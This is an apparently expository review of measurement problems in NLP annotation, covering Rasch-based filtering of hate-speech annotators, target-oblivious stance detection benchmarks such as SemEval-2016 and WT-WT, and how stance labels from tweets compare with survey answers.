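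The Rasch model also predicts how each annotator should answer, so Kennedy and colleagues used a statistic called infit to look for careless work. Infit is the sum of the squared gaps between a person's answers and the model's predictions, divided by the total expected from ordinary randomness under the model. A value near 1 is normal. Higher values mean the answers are more erratic than expected, and very low values mean they are suspiciously regular, as when someone favours the same option.

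They removed annotators with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, and those who had marked a target group in fewer than 20% of their comments. Together these rules removed 24% of annotators and left 8,472. Further checks, such as those on speed and location, reduced the number to 7,619. The public dataset has 7,912 annotators and 39,565 comments.

The rule about target groups is well justified. Most annotators marked a group in roughly three-quarters of their comments, but a second cluster did so in about one comment out of 26, even though every batch contained at least six comments known to target a group. Marking no group was the quickest way to earn the $7 fee because it let annotators skip the ten questions.

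The same rule would be harder to defend for the kettle post, which names no group. Annotators who thought it was a dig at the government could honestly skip the questions, so the score would come only from those who thought it was about refugees. Among them, those who read it as contempt would mark it as an attack on refugees, while those who read it as mockery of people who panic about boats might mark it as a defence. If their answers averaged out near zero, the score would match neither reading.

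More generally, infit doesn't distinguish a careless annotator from one with an unusual opinion. Suppose annotators answer one yes-or-no question about a set of posts, half hostile to immigrants and half hostile to conservatives. Ninety percent of annotators say "yes" to 88% of the first half and 12% of the second, and the other 10% do the reverse. Both groups say "yes" equally often, so the model gives everyone the same strictness. But infit would average about 0.7 in the majority and 3.7 in the minority. The cut-off of 1.9 would remove the minority, although its members are just as consistent as everyone else.

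If the camps were the same size, the model would predict a 50% chance of "yes" for every post, and infit would be 1 for every annotator. The fit would look excellent, and no annotator would be removed. But every post would get the same score, although no annotator considers the two kinds of post equally hateful.

These camps are invented, and real annotators surely agree about a lot more. The example shows the model's assumption that people put comments in the same order of hatefulness but differ in how much they tolerate, so their cut-offs fall at different points on the scale.

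Chew and colleagues point out that psychologists routinely test whether a construct has a single dimension before modeling it that way. Kennedy and colleagues do report that all ten questions correlate positively and that each fits the model reasonably well. This is evidence that the questions belong together, but it doesn't show that different people order the comments alike. The questions may not even form one dimension. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the questions on violence and genocide correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the rest. That could be because calls for violence are rare, or because incitement and contempt are partly separate.

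The builders also removed people whose strictness was extreme in either direction, which cuts off the ends of the range of opinion. Someone who sincerely thinks that almost nothing is hate speech may fit the model well, and the strictness term is supposed to handle this kind of difference. There can be technical reasons for the rule, since the model can't assign a finite strictness to a person who always gives the lowest answer.

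Researchers could check how much of the misfit was carelessness. Careless annotators should depart from the model's predictions in unrelated ways, while annotators who share an opinion should depart in the same way. The reference set suits this check because each of its comments received hundreds of ratings. But the check would need the removed annotators' answers, and about 3,200 of the original 11,143 annotators are missing from the public dataset.

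### Strictness that changes with the target

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested part of the assumption by asking whether annotators are equally strict whoever the comment is about. They estimated strictness twice for each of 4,276 Black or white annotators, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people.

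For comments of equal estimated hatefulness, the median Black annotator had 1.42 times the odds of choosing a more hateful answer when the target was Black, enough to turn a 50% chance into 59%. For white annotators the figure was 0.97, almost no difference. The tendency to choose more hateful answers also differed by annotators' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly by income or education.

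Leans varied widely within each racial group, and most were not statistically significant for individual annotators. This would be expected even if many of the leans were real, because each person rated only about six relevant comments. In a separate analysis of eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more likely to see hatefulness in comments about their own group, but Latino annotators were not, despite a large sample.

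So a single number for strictness isn't quite enough, though the average effect of race is modest. The white annotators' figure of 0.97 also needs careful interpretation, because more than 80% of annotators were white. The estimated hatefulness of a comment therefore mostly reflects white annotators' answers, and they are compared largely with themselves. If most annotators underestimate how hateful a certain kind of comment is, the model will treat the minority who notice as unusually lenient about what counts as hate, and adjust their answers towards the majority's.

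Sachdeva and colleagues argue that the majority should change, with white annotators trained to come closer to the sensitivity of the people targeted. That may well be right, but it's a judgment about whose view should set the standard, and it can't be derived from the model. Other researchers still use the corpus to study race. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) divides the corpus's annotators into white people and people of color, which would hide the difference between Black and Latino annotators.

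### Language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They kept the human estimates of each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty, and estimated only the models' strictness and thresholds. All nine models were less strict than the median human annotator, meaning they rated comments as hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be stricter (correlation 0.52).

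A single strictness score per model again hid differences between questions. The models were more likely than their overall strictness would predict to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. After looking at examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly. A team that replaced human annotators with these models could therefore find more hate speech and less dehumanization in the same comments.

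Sachdeva and Boudol built a new scale from the models' answers alone, and it put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further from the other questions, and the models' thresholds for them were out of order. On a working scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take more hatefulness than moving from "neutral" to "agree". For these questions it often didn't, so a higher answer was not a reliable sign of a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well with one another, with an alpha of 0.76 for violence.

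Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, made four of the nine models significantly stricter, lowering their odds of moving up to a more hateful answer by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. These were the four least capable models by the index Sachdeva and Boudol used, so this effect of question order may fade as models improve.

The models' strictness also depended on the target. All nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol present this comparison as a way to detect bias in models, but the differences could also come from bias among the annotators. Few of them were Muslim and 42% were Christian. If they underestimated hostility towards Muslims, a model that judged those comments correctly would look too strict.

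## Stance labels that can be predicted without the target

A stance is a position for or against a target, which can be a person, a policy, a movement or a claim. The same words can express opposite stances towards different targets. For example, one tweet about two planned mergers between American health insurers reads, "Analysts: Aetna-Humana Deal still Probable, Anthem-Cigna Unlikely." Its correct label is "support" when the target is the Aetna-Humana merger and "refute" when the target is the Anthem-Cigna merger.

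A target-oblivious model is given the text but not the target, so it should do badly at stance detection. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) found that on several benchmarks such models did about as well as models given both.

### How SemEval-2016 Task 6 labelled tweets

One of these benchmarks comes from *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, a research competition organised by Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) in which 19 teams took part. The benchmark's main part has five targets: atheism, "climate change is a real concern", the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion.

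The organisers searched Twitter for hashtags that were in favour of a target (#Hillary4President), against it (#HillNo) or neither (#Hillary2016). They then deleted these hashtags from the tweets so that the hashtags wouldn't reveal the stance.

Annotators saw a target and a tweet, and chose the most likely description of "the tweeter's stance or outlook towards the target". They could answer that the tweeter supported the target, opposed it or was neutral towards it, or that the tweet gave no clue. Fewer than 1% of tweets were labelled neutral, so the organisers merged the neutral and no-clue answers into "neither". Each label is inferred from a single tweet and may not match the tweeter's actual opinion.

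At least eight crowd workers judged each tweet. The organisers kept a tweet only if at least 60% of the workers agreed, or five out of eight. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) reports that 28% of tweets failed this test.

Dropping the tweets that annotators disagreed about raised agreement from 73.1% to 81.85%, without any annotator changing an answer. These percentages are the average share of annotators who chose the most popular answer for each tweet, with no correction for chance. Eight people choosing at random among three answers would average about 51%.

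If 40% of annotators think the kettle post is against refugees, 30% think it supports them and 30% choose "neither", the 60% rule would discard the post about 71% of the time. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles tweets whose stance is hard to read.

### What the tweet and the target each contribute

Kaushal and colleagues trained two versions of BERT on the SemEval tweets, one with the target and one without. The table also includes two ways of guessing the label without reading the tweet. The target-only figure can be calculated from the competition's published label shares.

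| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "against") | 57.2% |
| The target only (guess its most common label) | 66.2% |
| The tweet only | 70.8% |
| The tweet and the target | 73.8% |

Showing the model the target added only three points. The target can often be inferred from the tweet, so this small gain doesn't prove that the tweet-only model didn't use it. About 70% of the Clinton tweets mention her by name, and a model that identifies her as the subject can also learn that most tweets about her are against her.

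*Stanceformer* (Garg and Caragea, 2024) reports a similar result on four of the five targets. Hiding the target lowered the F1 score from 0.642 to 0.626 for a version of BERT trained on tweets, and from 0.613 to 0.601 for standard BERT.

It was also possible to do well on the competition's official score without reading the tweets. The score was the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against", each calculated over all the targets together. Guessing each target's most common label would have scored 0.652, higher than 14 of the 19 teams. The winners scored 0.678. Guessing does well because most climate tweets are in favour and most tweets about the other targets are against, so it gets many tweets of both kinds right. When Mohammad and colleagues scored each target separately and averaged the results, the score for guessing fell to 0.401 and the winners' score to 0.560.

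The target matters more when a tweet expresses an opinion about something else, as about a third of the SemEval tweets do. For example, someone who calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is probably against Donald Trump. Mohammad and colleagues trained a simple classifier that scored 0.750 on tweets about the target itself but 0.430 on tweets like this one, barely above the 0.413 for guessing from the target alone.

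### Near-human scores on merger tweets

The merger tweet comes from WT-WT, a dataset of 51,284 labelled examples built around five corporate mergers and introduced in *Will-They-Won't-They* (Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020). Ten finance specialists labelled the tweets, with two to six people on each, and their average kappa was 0.67.

WT-WT labels a tweet "support" if it states that the merger will happen and "refute" if it voices doubt. The other labels are "comment" and "unrelated". These labels don't quite record stance in the usual sense. One tweet warned that cancer patients would suffer if the pharmacy chain CVS bought Aetna, and called this "Terrible!" Its correct label is "comment" because it gives no view on whether the merger will go ahead, so someone using WT-WT to measure public approval of the merger would miss this tweet's opposition.

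Kaushal and colleagues trained models on three health mergers and tested them on a fourth. This is a harder test than SemEval, because the model can't learn in advance which label is most common for the target. Even so, the average F1 score was 0.720 whether or not the models were given the target, close to the human score of 0.736.

The human figure comes from one additional expert, who labelled 3,000 of the tweets, and it may be too low. Conforti and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.88 between this expert and the gold labels, but the accuracy they give for each label implies a kappa of only about 0.7. If 0.88 is right, the models were further from human performance than the comparison suggests.

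The models could predict stance without the target because only 2% of the tweets had labels for more than one target. A model rarely had to predict two different stances for the same tweet, so it could rely on vocabulary and tone. The word "block" appeared in 22% of the "refute" tweets about health mergers, and "billion" in 26% of the "support" tweets.

Kaushal and colleagues call such cues spurious, which seems too strong for "block", since a person would also take news that a judge had blocked a merger as a reason to doubt that the merger will happen. The problem is that the dataset has few tweets in which one merger is blocked and the question is about another.

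Tweets with different labels also differed in tone. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), a sentiment program scored "support" tweets 0.24 on average and "refute" tweets 0.66. One would expect the opposite. The figures may be swapped, or the program may have misjudged business news because it was trained on film reviews. A model could use a gap this large to predict stance, whichever label scored higher.

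The target did help when the subject changed. Models trained on the health mergers and tested on Disney's purchase of 21st Century Fox scored 0.433 with the target and 0.347 without it. Both scores are poor, but the gap suggests that models with and without the target don't always score equally, as they did on the health mergers.

### Rebuilding the data so that the target matters

Kaushal and colleagues then built a new dataset, tWT-WT, by giving the same tweets more targets. They did this in three steps.

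1. They created an opposite target for each merger, namely that it would not happen. A tweet that had been "support" for the original target became "refute" for the opposite one, and the reverse. Tone no longer predicted the label, because each of these tweets now appeared with both.
2. They paired tweets about one merger with a different merger and labelled the new pair "unrelated". The same vocabulary therefore appeared under different labels.
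3. They added opposite targets for a random half of the "comment" examples and three-quarters of the "unrelated" ones, keeping the labels unchanged. Without this step, a model could have learned that an opposite target always meant "support" or "refute".

Take a tweet reporting that a judge had rejected Aetna's bid for Humana:

| Target | Label |
|---|---|
| Aetna and Humana will merge | Refute |
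| Aetna and Humana will not merge | Support |
| Two other companies will merge | Unrelated |

The new dataset has 111,596 pairs of tweets and targets. On the health mergers, the average F1 score was 0.264 without the target and 0.510 with it, while random guessing scored 0.222.

The score without the target had to be low, because a model that sees only the tweet must give the same answer in all three rows and can get at most one right. The 0.510 from the model that sees the target is more informative, because it shows that the model still did poorly when it had to use the target. TAN, an older system designed specifically to use the target, scored only 0.258.

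But tWT-WT also partly tests skills other than understanding stance. A model can handle many of the added examples by checking whether the company names match and reversing its answer when the target contains a "not". Neither skill is enough for the tweet about two mergers, where the model has to work out which prediction belongs to which deal. Difficulty with negation, which the original task didn't involve, may also explain part of the fall from 0.720 to 0.510.

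### Why tone is a poor substitute for stance

Researchers have used sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, to measure opinion on elections and Brexit. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the counterexample "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

A tweet's sentiment often doesn't match its stance. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, found that over 56% of the SemEval tweets that favoured their target were negative in sentiment. One called climate change the world's biggest terror threat, which counts as favouring the target "climate change is a real concern". "Life is our first and most basic human right" is positive but opposes legal abortion. Aldayel and Magdy also collected 6,324 replies about antisemitism, gender, immigration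 and LGBTQ issues, and 54% of the favourable ones were negative.

About 61% of all the SemEval tweets are negative, and those in favour of their target are only slightly less negative than the rest. But the link between sentiment and stance differs by target, which this average doesn't show. "Remember, #God has it all worked out" is cheerful and is labelled "against" atheism, while a cheerful tweet about Clinton probably supports her.

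Mohammad and colleagues tested how well a program could predict stance from sentiment alone if it judged sentiment perfectly. At least five annotators labelled the language of each SemEval tweet as positive, negative or neither, without seeing the target. For each target, the researchers then matched positive and negative to "favour" and "against" in whichever way gave the better score.

Even with this advantage, sentiment averaged 0.531 over the five targets, compared with 0.580 for a classifier that used short sequences of words and letters. Sentiment did better than the classifier for Clinton (0.622 against 0.586) and slightly better for atheism and feminism, but much worse for abortion (0.413 against 0.664). Tone can therefore be a useful clue to stance, but how useful it is and which stance it suggests depend on the target.

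### When a post reveals its stance without the target

A model that succeeds without the target hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (Li and Scarton, 2023) studies replies to tweets that spread rumours. The target is the rumour, and the labels are "support", "deny", "query" and "comment". A reply that says "Fake news" denies the rumour, whatever the rumour is.

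Two annotators read replies without the original tweet, guessed each reply's stance and said whether they needed the original. A reply counted as readable on its own only if they said they didn't need the original and their guess matched the gold label. In the validation set, 51% of "deny" replies met this criterion, compared with 29% of "support" replies. In the test set, the shares were 72% and 13%. The annotators' kappa was 0.565, so the exact shares are uncertain.

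Much of the success of target-oblivious models on rumours comes from replies that can be understood on their own. Li and Scarton's tweet-only model scored 0.749 on these replies and 0.346 on the others, measured by a variant of F1 that penalises misses more heavily.

But giving a model the original tweet didn't help where it should have. With the tweet, the model scored 0.329 on the replies that needed it. When Li and Scarton replaced the original with a tweet about a different rumour, the model kept 83% of its answers for the "deny" replies that needed the original, so it was making little use of the target.

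Their explanation works less well for SemEval and WT-WT. A reply like "This is false" refers to the post above it, so a reader can tell it rejects something, but a standalone tweet about Jeb Bush has no stance towards Trump until someone asks about Trump.

### Whether newer language models use the target

BERT learns from thousands of labelled tweets, so it easily picks up a dataset's quirks. Researchers now often prompt a language model with only the tweet and the target. A model that hasn't been trained on WT-WT has less opportunity to learn that "billion" tends to go with the label "support", but it may have other biases.

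*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards "support" for positive texts and "against" for negative ones. Telling the models not to rely on sentiment didn't reliably help. These models are old now, but newer work has found other misleading cues. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) reports that models wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana, and African American English with opposition to Trump.

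More recent models do respond to information about the target. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3. Adding a short description of the target to the prompt raised the average F1 score by 5.1 points out of 100 on SemEval and 3.5 on WT-WT, but made almost no difference on German tweets about COVID-19 measures. Every prompt already named the target, so these results don't show how well the models would have done without it.

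Extra text can also mislead a model. Beck and colleagues cite *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025), which found that adding extracts from Wikipedia or web searches lowered scores by up to 27.9 points across eight models. The models tended to predict the stance of the added text instead of the tweet's.

Deleting the target from the prompt tests whether a model needs it, but the results are hard to interpret because the model may no longer understand the question. Li and Scarton tried this with an early chat model based on LLaMA. Restoring the original tweet raised the model's score from 0.319 to 0.685 on replies that people could judge without the tweet, but only from 0.227 to 0.318 on replies that people needed the tweet to judge. The tweet may have helped the model mainly by making the task clearer.

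A better test keeps the tweet and changes the target so that the correct answer changes too. Mohammad and colleagues point out that a tweet in favour of legal abortion would be "against" if the target were the pro-life movement. A model that answers "favour" both times isn't using the target properly. The SemEval labels have been public for a decade, so new pairs would also reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers.

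Another approach is to have the model find the targets itself. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), models read comments from the Chinese platform Weibo, list the people, events or actions under discussion, and give a separate stance for each. One comment can then have several labels, as the merger tweet does. But a low score could mean the model picked the wrong targets or misread the stance, so researchers need to score target identification and stance separately.

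## Stance read from tweets compared with survey answers

The SemEval organisers asked annotators to judge "the tweeter's stance" without asking the tweeters themselves. Researchers who want to replace opinion polls with social media need such labels to be close to what the tweeters would have told a pollster. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) tested this in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* by comparing labels for 1,129 American Twitter users with the same people's survey answers.

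Expressed stance is the position a text conveys, perceived stance is what an annotator infers about the writer, and self-reported stance is what the writer answers when asked. Someone who has doubts about a vaccine may still post a cheerful photo from the clinic. An annotator would probably label that person pro-vaccine, though the person might mention the doubts in a survey. Researchers don't agree on which of these "stance" refers to. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) found 28 uses of the word in 19 studies.

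### Turning answers and tweets into the same three labels

The survey answers came from the COVID States Project, an online survey with about 20,000 respondents in each wave. About 14% of respondents volunteered a Twitter handle. Joseph and colleagues chose four targets and sorted these people's answers into "pro", "anti" and "neutral". The percentages are based on respondents who had a valid handle and answered the relevant questions.

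| Target | Pro | Anti | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Voted or would vote for Trump (32%) | Voted or would vote for Biden (60%) | Unsure (8%) |
| Masks | Followed mask guidelines closely (66%) | Called masks ineffective, or followed the guidelines "not at all closely" (15%) | Other answers (18%) |
| Lockdowns | On average, strongly approved of four restrictions (60%) | On average, strongly disapproved (3%) | Anything in between (37%) |
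| COVID-19 vaccines | Vaccinated, or extremely likely to be (43%) | Extremely unlikely to be vaccinated (14%) | Anything in between (44%) |

They then searched these people's tweets for keywords about each target. For each target, they sampled roughly equal numbers of pro, anti and neutral users, with a mix of frequent and occasional tweeters, and took one tweet per user.

Five of the researchers labelled the resulting 1,372 tweets. Two of them judged each tweet without knowing the user's survey answers, and a third settled any disagreement. Annotators had to label the user as pro, anti or neutral, making their best guess if unsure. They also recorded their confidence. "Very confident" was for stances stated outright in the tweet. "Somewhat confident" was for reasonable inferences, such as guessing that someone who supports masks also supports vaccines. "Not at all confident" was for tweets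 with nothing about the user's stance, where an annotator might have to guess from the profile picture.

### Why the confident labels look so good

Agreement depended heavily on confidence. The alpha values in this table come from *(Mis)alignment Between Stance in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, slides by one of the researchers, Shugars (2025).

| Target | Tweets with at least one very confident annotator | Alpha, both very confident | Alpha, one very and one somewhat confident |
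|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 72% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Vaccines | 60% | about 0.92 | about 0.91 |
| Trump | 52% | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Lockdowns | 39% | 0.97 | 0.78 |

For the other 61% of lockdown tweets, where neither annotator was very confident, alpha was only 0.40. Some of the least confident combinations had an alpha below zero, meaning agreement was worse than chance.

Many tweets about lockdown didn't express a clear position on the policy. About 6% mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents. A parent can find lockdown miserable and still think it necessary, so a complaint about being stuck at home with children doesn't reveal a stance.

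A benchmark builder could easily make this dataset look better by dropping the tweets that annotators were unsure about. Keeping only tweets where both annotators were very confident would raise alpha for lockdowns to 0.97 but remove almost four-fifths of the tweets. The remaining tweets would come from people who state their views outright.

Suppose 1,000 people tweet about lockdowns, of whom 300 support them, 200 oppose them and 500 are undecided. If 40% of supporters, 60% of opponents and 5% of the undecided state their position explicitly, a dataset limited to explicit tweets will cover 120 supporters, 120 opponents and 25 undecided people. Supporters and opponents appear evenly split and few people appear undecided, although half of the original 1,000 are undecided and supporters outnumber opponents. Near-perfect agreement between annotators would not reveal this distortion.

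Filtering can raise model scores too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o infer whether users of a debating website had described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. Its F1 score for single posts was 0.647, where random guessing would give 0.5. The score was above 0.8 on the posts where the model was most confident and around 0.5 on those where it was least confident. A benchmark made only of the high-confidence posts would make party allegiance seem much easier to infer than it is.

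Dataset builders can record annotators' uncertainty. For *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of replies to rumours, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they chose 3 or lower, they had to add a second-choice label or mark the reply as highly uncertain.

### Where the labels and the survey disagreed

Joseph and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with the survey answers, leaving out tweets where either annotator was not at all confident. The remaining labels matched the survey almost every time for several stances, including anti-Trump, pro-mask, pro-vaccine, and clearly for or against lockdowns.

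Annotators identified almost none of the neutral stances for any of the four targets. They mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no sign of a stance, and they were rarely confident in those labels.

Even among users who took a side in the survey, about 30% of those labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had taken the opposite side, as had about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump. When annotators labelled someone pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown, the label matched their survey answer more than 90% of the time.

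The 30% and 25% figures depend on the sampling, which made each survey stance about equally common. If annotators labelled nearly all the pro-vaccine users correctly, a 30% mismatch among pro-vaccine labels means they labelled about 43% of the anti-vaccine users as pro-vaccine. In the survey itself, pro-vaccine people outnumber anti-vaccine people three to one, so the same error rate would make only about 12% of the pro-vaccine labels wrong. The share would be about 9% for masks and about 15% for anti-Trump labels.

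Even so, the error could badly distort an estimate of public opinion. Among survey respondents who took a side on vaccines, 25% were opposed. If annotators misread 43% of those opponents, the labels would show only 14% opposed.

### What could explain the mismatches

Some people probably changed their minds between answering the survey and tweeting. Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, while most tweets about masks came in July or later. Many of the vaccine tweets were about people getting their shots, sometimes months after they had answered a survey question about a vaccine that didn't exist yet.

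Joseph and colleagues could test whether changes of opinion over time explained the whole mismatch between tweets and survey answers, because many people answered the survey more than once. If such changes were the only cause, a tweet and a survey answer two months apart should match about as often as two survey answers two months apart. But the survey answers matched each other substantially more often, whatever the gap, even when it was less than a month, so changes of opinion can't be the whole explanation.

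The test doesn't show what the rest of the explanation is, though. The comparison seems to include neutral answers. Someone who gives a neutral answer in two surveys counts as a match, but a neutral person's tweet almost never matches their survey answer, because annotators rarely identified that stance correctly. Since about a third of the sampled users were neutral, tweets and surveys could match only about two-thirds of the time even if annotators judged everyone else correctly. Repeating the test without neutral answers would show whether people who take a side also appear to hold different views on Twitter.

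Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tend to post once they have made up their minds, so Twitter shows few of the doubts that a survey picks up. That would explain the missing neutral stances, but so would the instructions, because annotators who must always guess will often pick a side for an undecided person who has posted a joke about masks. The study can't separate these two explanations.

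The mismatches may also arise because people follow different norms on Twitter and in a survey. They consistently leaned liberal, and Twitter's users were more liberal than the public at the time, so some conservatives may have kept quiet or softened their views. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), survey participants said that the opinions they post differ from their private beliefs and that they feel inclined to conform. But 29% said they exaggerate their opinions on social media, so social pressure doesn't always make people sound more moderate.

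The labelling rules could also have produced a liberal lean. Annotators were allowed to infer support for vaccines from support for masks, and the comparison included these inferences if the annotators were "somewhat confident" in them. Someone who supported masks but distrusted the vaccine could then be labelled pro-vaccine. The mismatch would come from the annotator's mistake, not from the tweeter changing their mind or self-censoring. Joseph and colleagues could check this by repeating the comparison using only tweets that both annotators were very confident about.

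Lockdowns pose a further problem because the word covers many policies. The survey measured support for them with four questions, on staying at home, closing businesses, cancelling large events and limiting restaurants to takeaway. Someone can want concerts cancelled and shops open, and a tweet may mention only one of these. Joseph and colleagues suggest labelling different aspects of such a target separately.

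### The survey is a measurement too

The survey labels also depend on choices about answer options and cutoffs, so they can't simply be treated as the truth. Each lockdown question had four possible answers, from "strongly disapprove" (1 point) to "strongly approve" (4 points), with no neutral option. Joseph and colleagues labelled anyone with a total between 7 and 13 as neutral. A person who chose "approve" (3 points) for all four restrictions would score 12 and count as neutral. If that person tweeted in favour of lockdowns, an annotator who labelled them "pro" would be marked wrong.

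People who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated also counted as neutral, so some of the neutral stances that annotators missed were mild opinions that the cut-offs classed as neutral. This can't explain all of them, because annotators also missed the neutral stance on Trump, which meant only that a person was unsure about their vote.

The mask-wearing question was about behaviour over the past week, so using it to measure stance could misclassify people in either direction. Someone who thought masks worked but didn't bother to wear one would count as anti-mask.

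The 1,129 users are also a selected group, since they had to use Twitter, volunteer a handle and tweet about one of the targets. Volunteering a handle may add little bias. In *@Who?*, Appel and Haas (2024) studied five datasets with over 31,000 respondents and found few systematic differences between people who said they used Twitter and those who supplied a valid handle, although Twitter users differed from the full survey samples. But a five-country study by Conor Gaughan and Alex Cernat, summarised by Digisurvor (2026), a research project on linking surveys to online data, found that consent to share tweets varied with age, trust in social media companies and how often people posted about politics.

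Some handles may have belonged to someone else. Joseph and colleagues removed obvious fakes like @john, but they couldn't catch every one. Wrong handles would produce errors in the direction they observed, because a stranger would be more likely to support vaccines than oppose them. It would take many wrong handles to account for 43% of the anti-vaccine users, so this is probably a minor cause.

Tweets and survey answers may match better on other topics. *Social desirability and the willingness to provide social media* compared survey answers with tweets about paying higher taxes and prices to protect the environment and found similar tendencies in both.

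A survey is also the wrong standard for some purposes. *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026) studies posts by prominent public figures and points out that the public reads these posts whether or not the figures believe them. Someone studying what audiences see needs the stance a post expresses, and a politician's private doubts don't make a label for that stance wrong.

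### Different meanings of "neutral"

In the survey, a neutral person was undecided or had a moderate view, but in stance datasets the corresponding label often means that the annotator couldn't find a stance. The guidelines for *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on Truth Social, apply the neutral label to replies that are irrelevant, vague, off-topic or promotional, as well as to those that take no clear side.

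The difference matters when someone adds up the labels. Beck and colleagues built a dataset of German tweets about the government's COVID-19 measures in which 80% of tweets are labelled "none", 10% are for the measures and 9% are against them. These figures don't show that four in five of the tweeters had no opinion on the measures.

Annotators also often disagree about whether a tweet reveals a stance at all. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), an Arabic stance dataset, 66% of the disagreements about stance were between "none" and one of the two sides. Offering "undecided" and "can't tell" as separate answers would help, but only if annotators use both, and the SemEval annotators hardly ever used both.

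### Telling annotators more about the tweeter

One remedy for a tweet that contains too little information is to show annotators something else about its author. Two of the same researchers had tried this earlier in *ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017), which used 562 tweets from the 2016 US election campaign, all by registered Democrats or Republicans. For each tweet, at least three crowd workers in each of six conditions judged whether the user supported Trump or Clinton.

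| What workers saw besides the tweet | Average share of workers agreeing with the majority | F1 score of a classifier trained on the majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 0.61 |
| Profile picture and name | 83% | 0.68 |
| Full profile, with description | 82% | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 84% | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 88% | 0.70 |
| Party registration | 88% | 0.68 |

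The majority labels from all six conditions agreed for only 43% of the tweets, and agreement with the majority fell to 77% when the researchers pooled all the labels. Chance could produce figures like these even if context had no effect on the labels. Suppose that, whatever the context, everyone agreed on a third of the tweets and workers split 60 to 40 on the rest. Three workers would then match their own majority 84% of the time on average, as they did with no context. But the majorities from six separate groups of three would all agree for only 38% of tweets, and agreement in a pool of eighteen labels would be about 75%.

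The kinds of mistakes workers made are better evidence. Workers given no context or only a profile often answered "neutral" for people who seemed to support a candidate. When they saw the party registration, they tended to pick a side even where the other conditions suggested no clear stance. The researchers inspected 90 disputed tweets and found that workers who knew the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text.

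Party registration is a sensible clue to how someone will vote, but it doesn't show what a particular tweet expresses. A label based on it could be wrong about the tweet even if it is right about the person. *ConStance* defines stance as a stable property of the user, so a worker who correctly sees no stance in a tweet can still count as mistaken.

The researchers then built a statistical model, also called ConStance, to combine the six sets of labels. It assumes that each user has a true stance, that each type of context skews the labels in a typical way, and that each worker adds errors of their own. It estimated that an ideal worker who saw only the tweet would recognise a Trump supporter about 65% of the time and answer "neutral" the other 35%. The model estimates these errors and trains a classifier together, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier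 trained on majority labels.

All these scores come from a test on 318 other users. The researchers judged each user's stance after reading everything they could find about that person. These judgments are better informed than a guess from one tweet, but they are still perceived stances, and the 2021 study shows why that can matter.

Extra context has mixed effects on language models too. When Beck and colleagues added the user's biography to the prompt, the average F1 score rose by 2.7 points out of 100 on English tweets about COVID-19 and fell by 4.0 on the merger tweets. Adding other tweets by the same user to a prompt with a few worked examples lowered the SemEval score by 5.2 points. Beck and colleagues blame irrelevant information. But the SemEval annotators had seen only one tweet, so a model that correctly inferred a user's opinion from the other tweets could be marked wrong.

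### Building the measure from survey questions

Another approach is to compare tweets with the survey's own statements. In *Improving Stance Detection by Leveraging Measurement Knowledge from Social Sciences*, Fang, Giachanou and Bagheri (2022) looked for tweets by Dutch parties and politicians that favoured traditional gender roles, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they checked whether a tweet implied "I am in favour of traditional gender role division". In the other, they checked it against eleven statements from an established survey, such as one about family life suffering when a mother works full-time, and averaged the results.

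When the model used the survey statements, seven of the ten tweets it ranked highest actually favoured traditional roles, compared with one when it used the single sentence. Among the top hundred, the numbers were 42 and 22. GPT-3.5's accuracy on 200 tweets also rose, from 58% to 72.5%. This makes sense because many politicians tweet about childcare or working mothers, while few tweet about "gender role division". The survey statements gave the measure better content validity.

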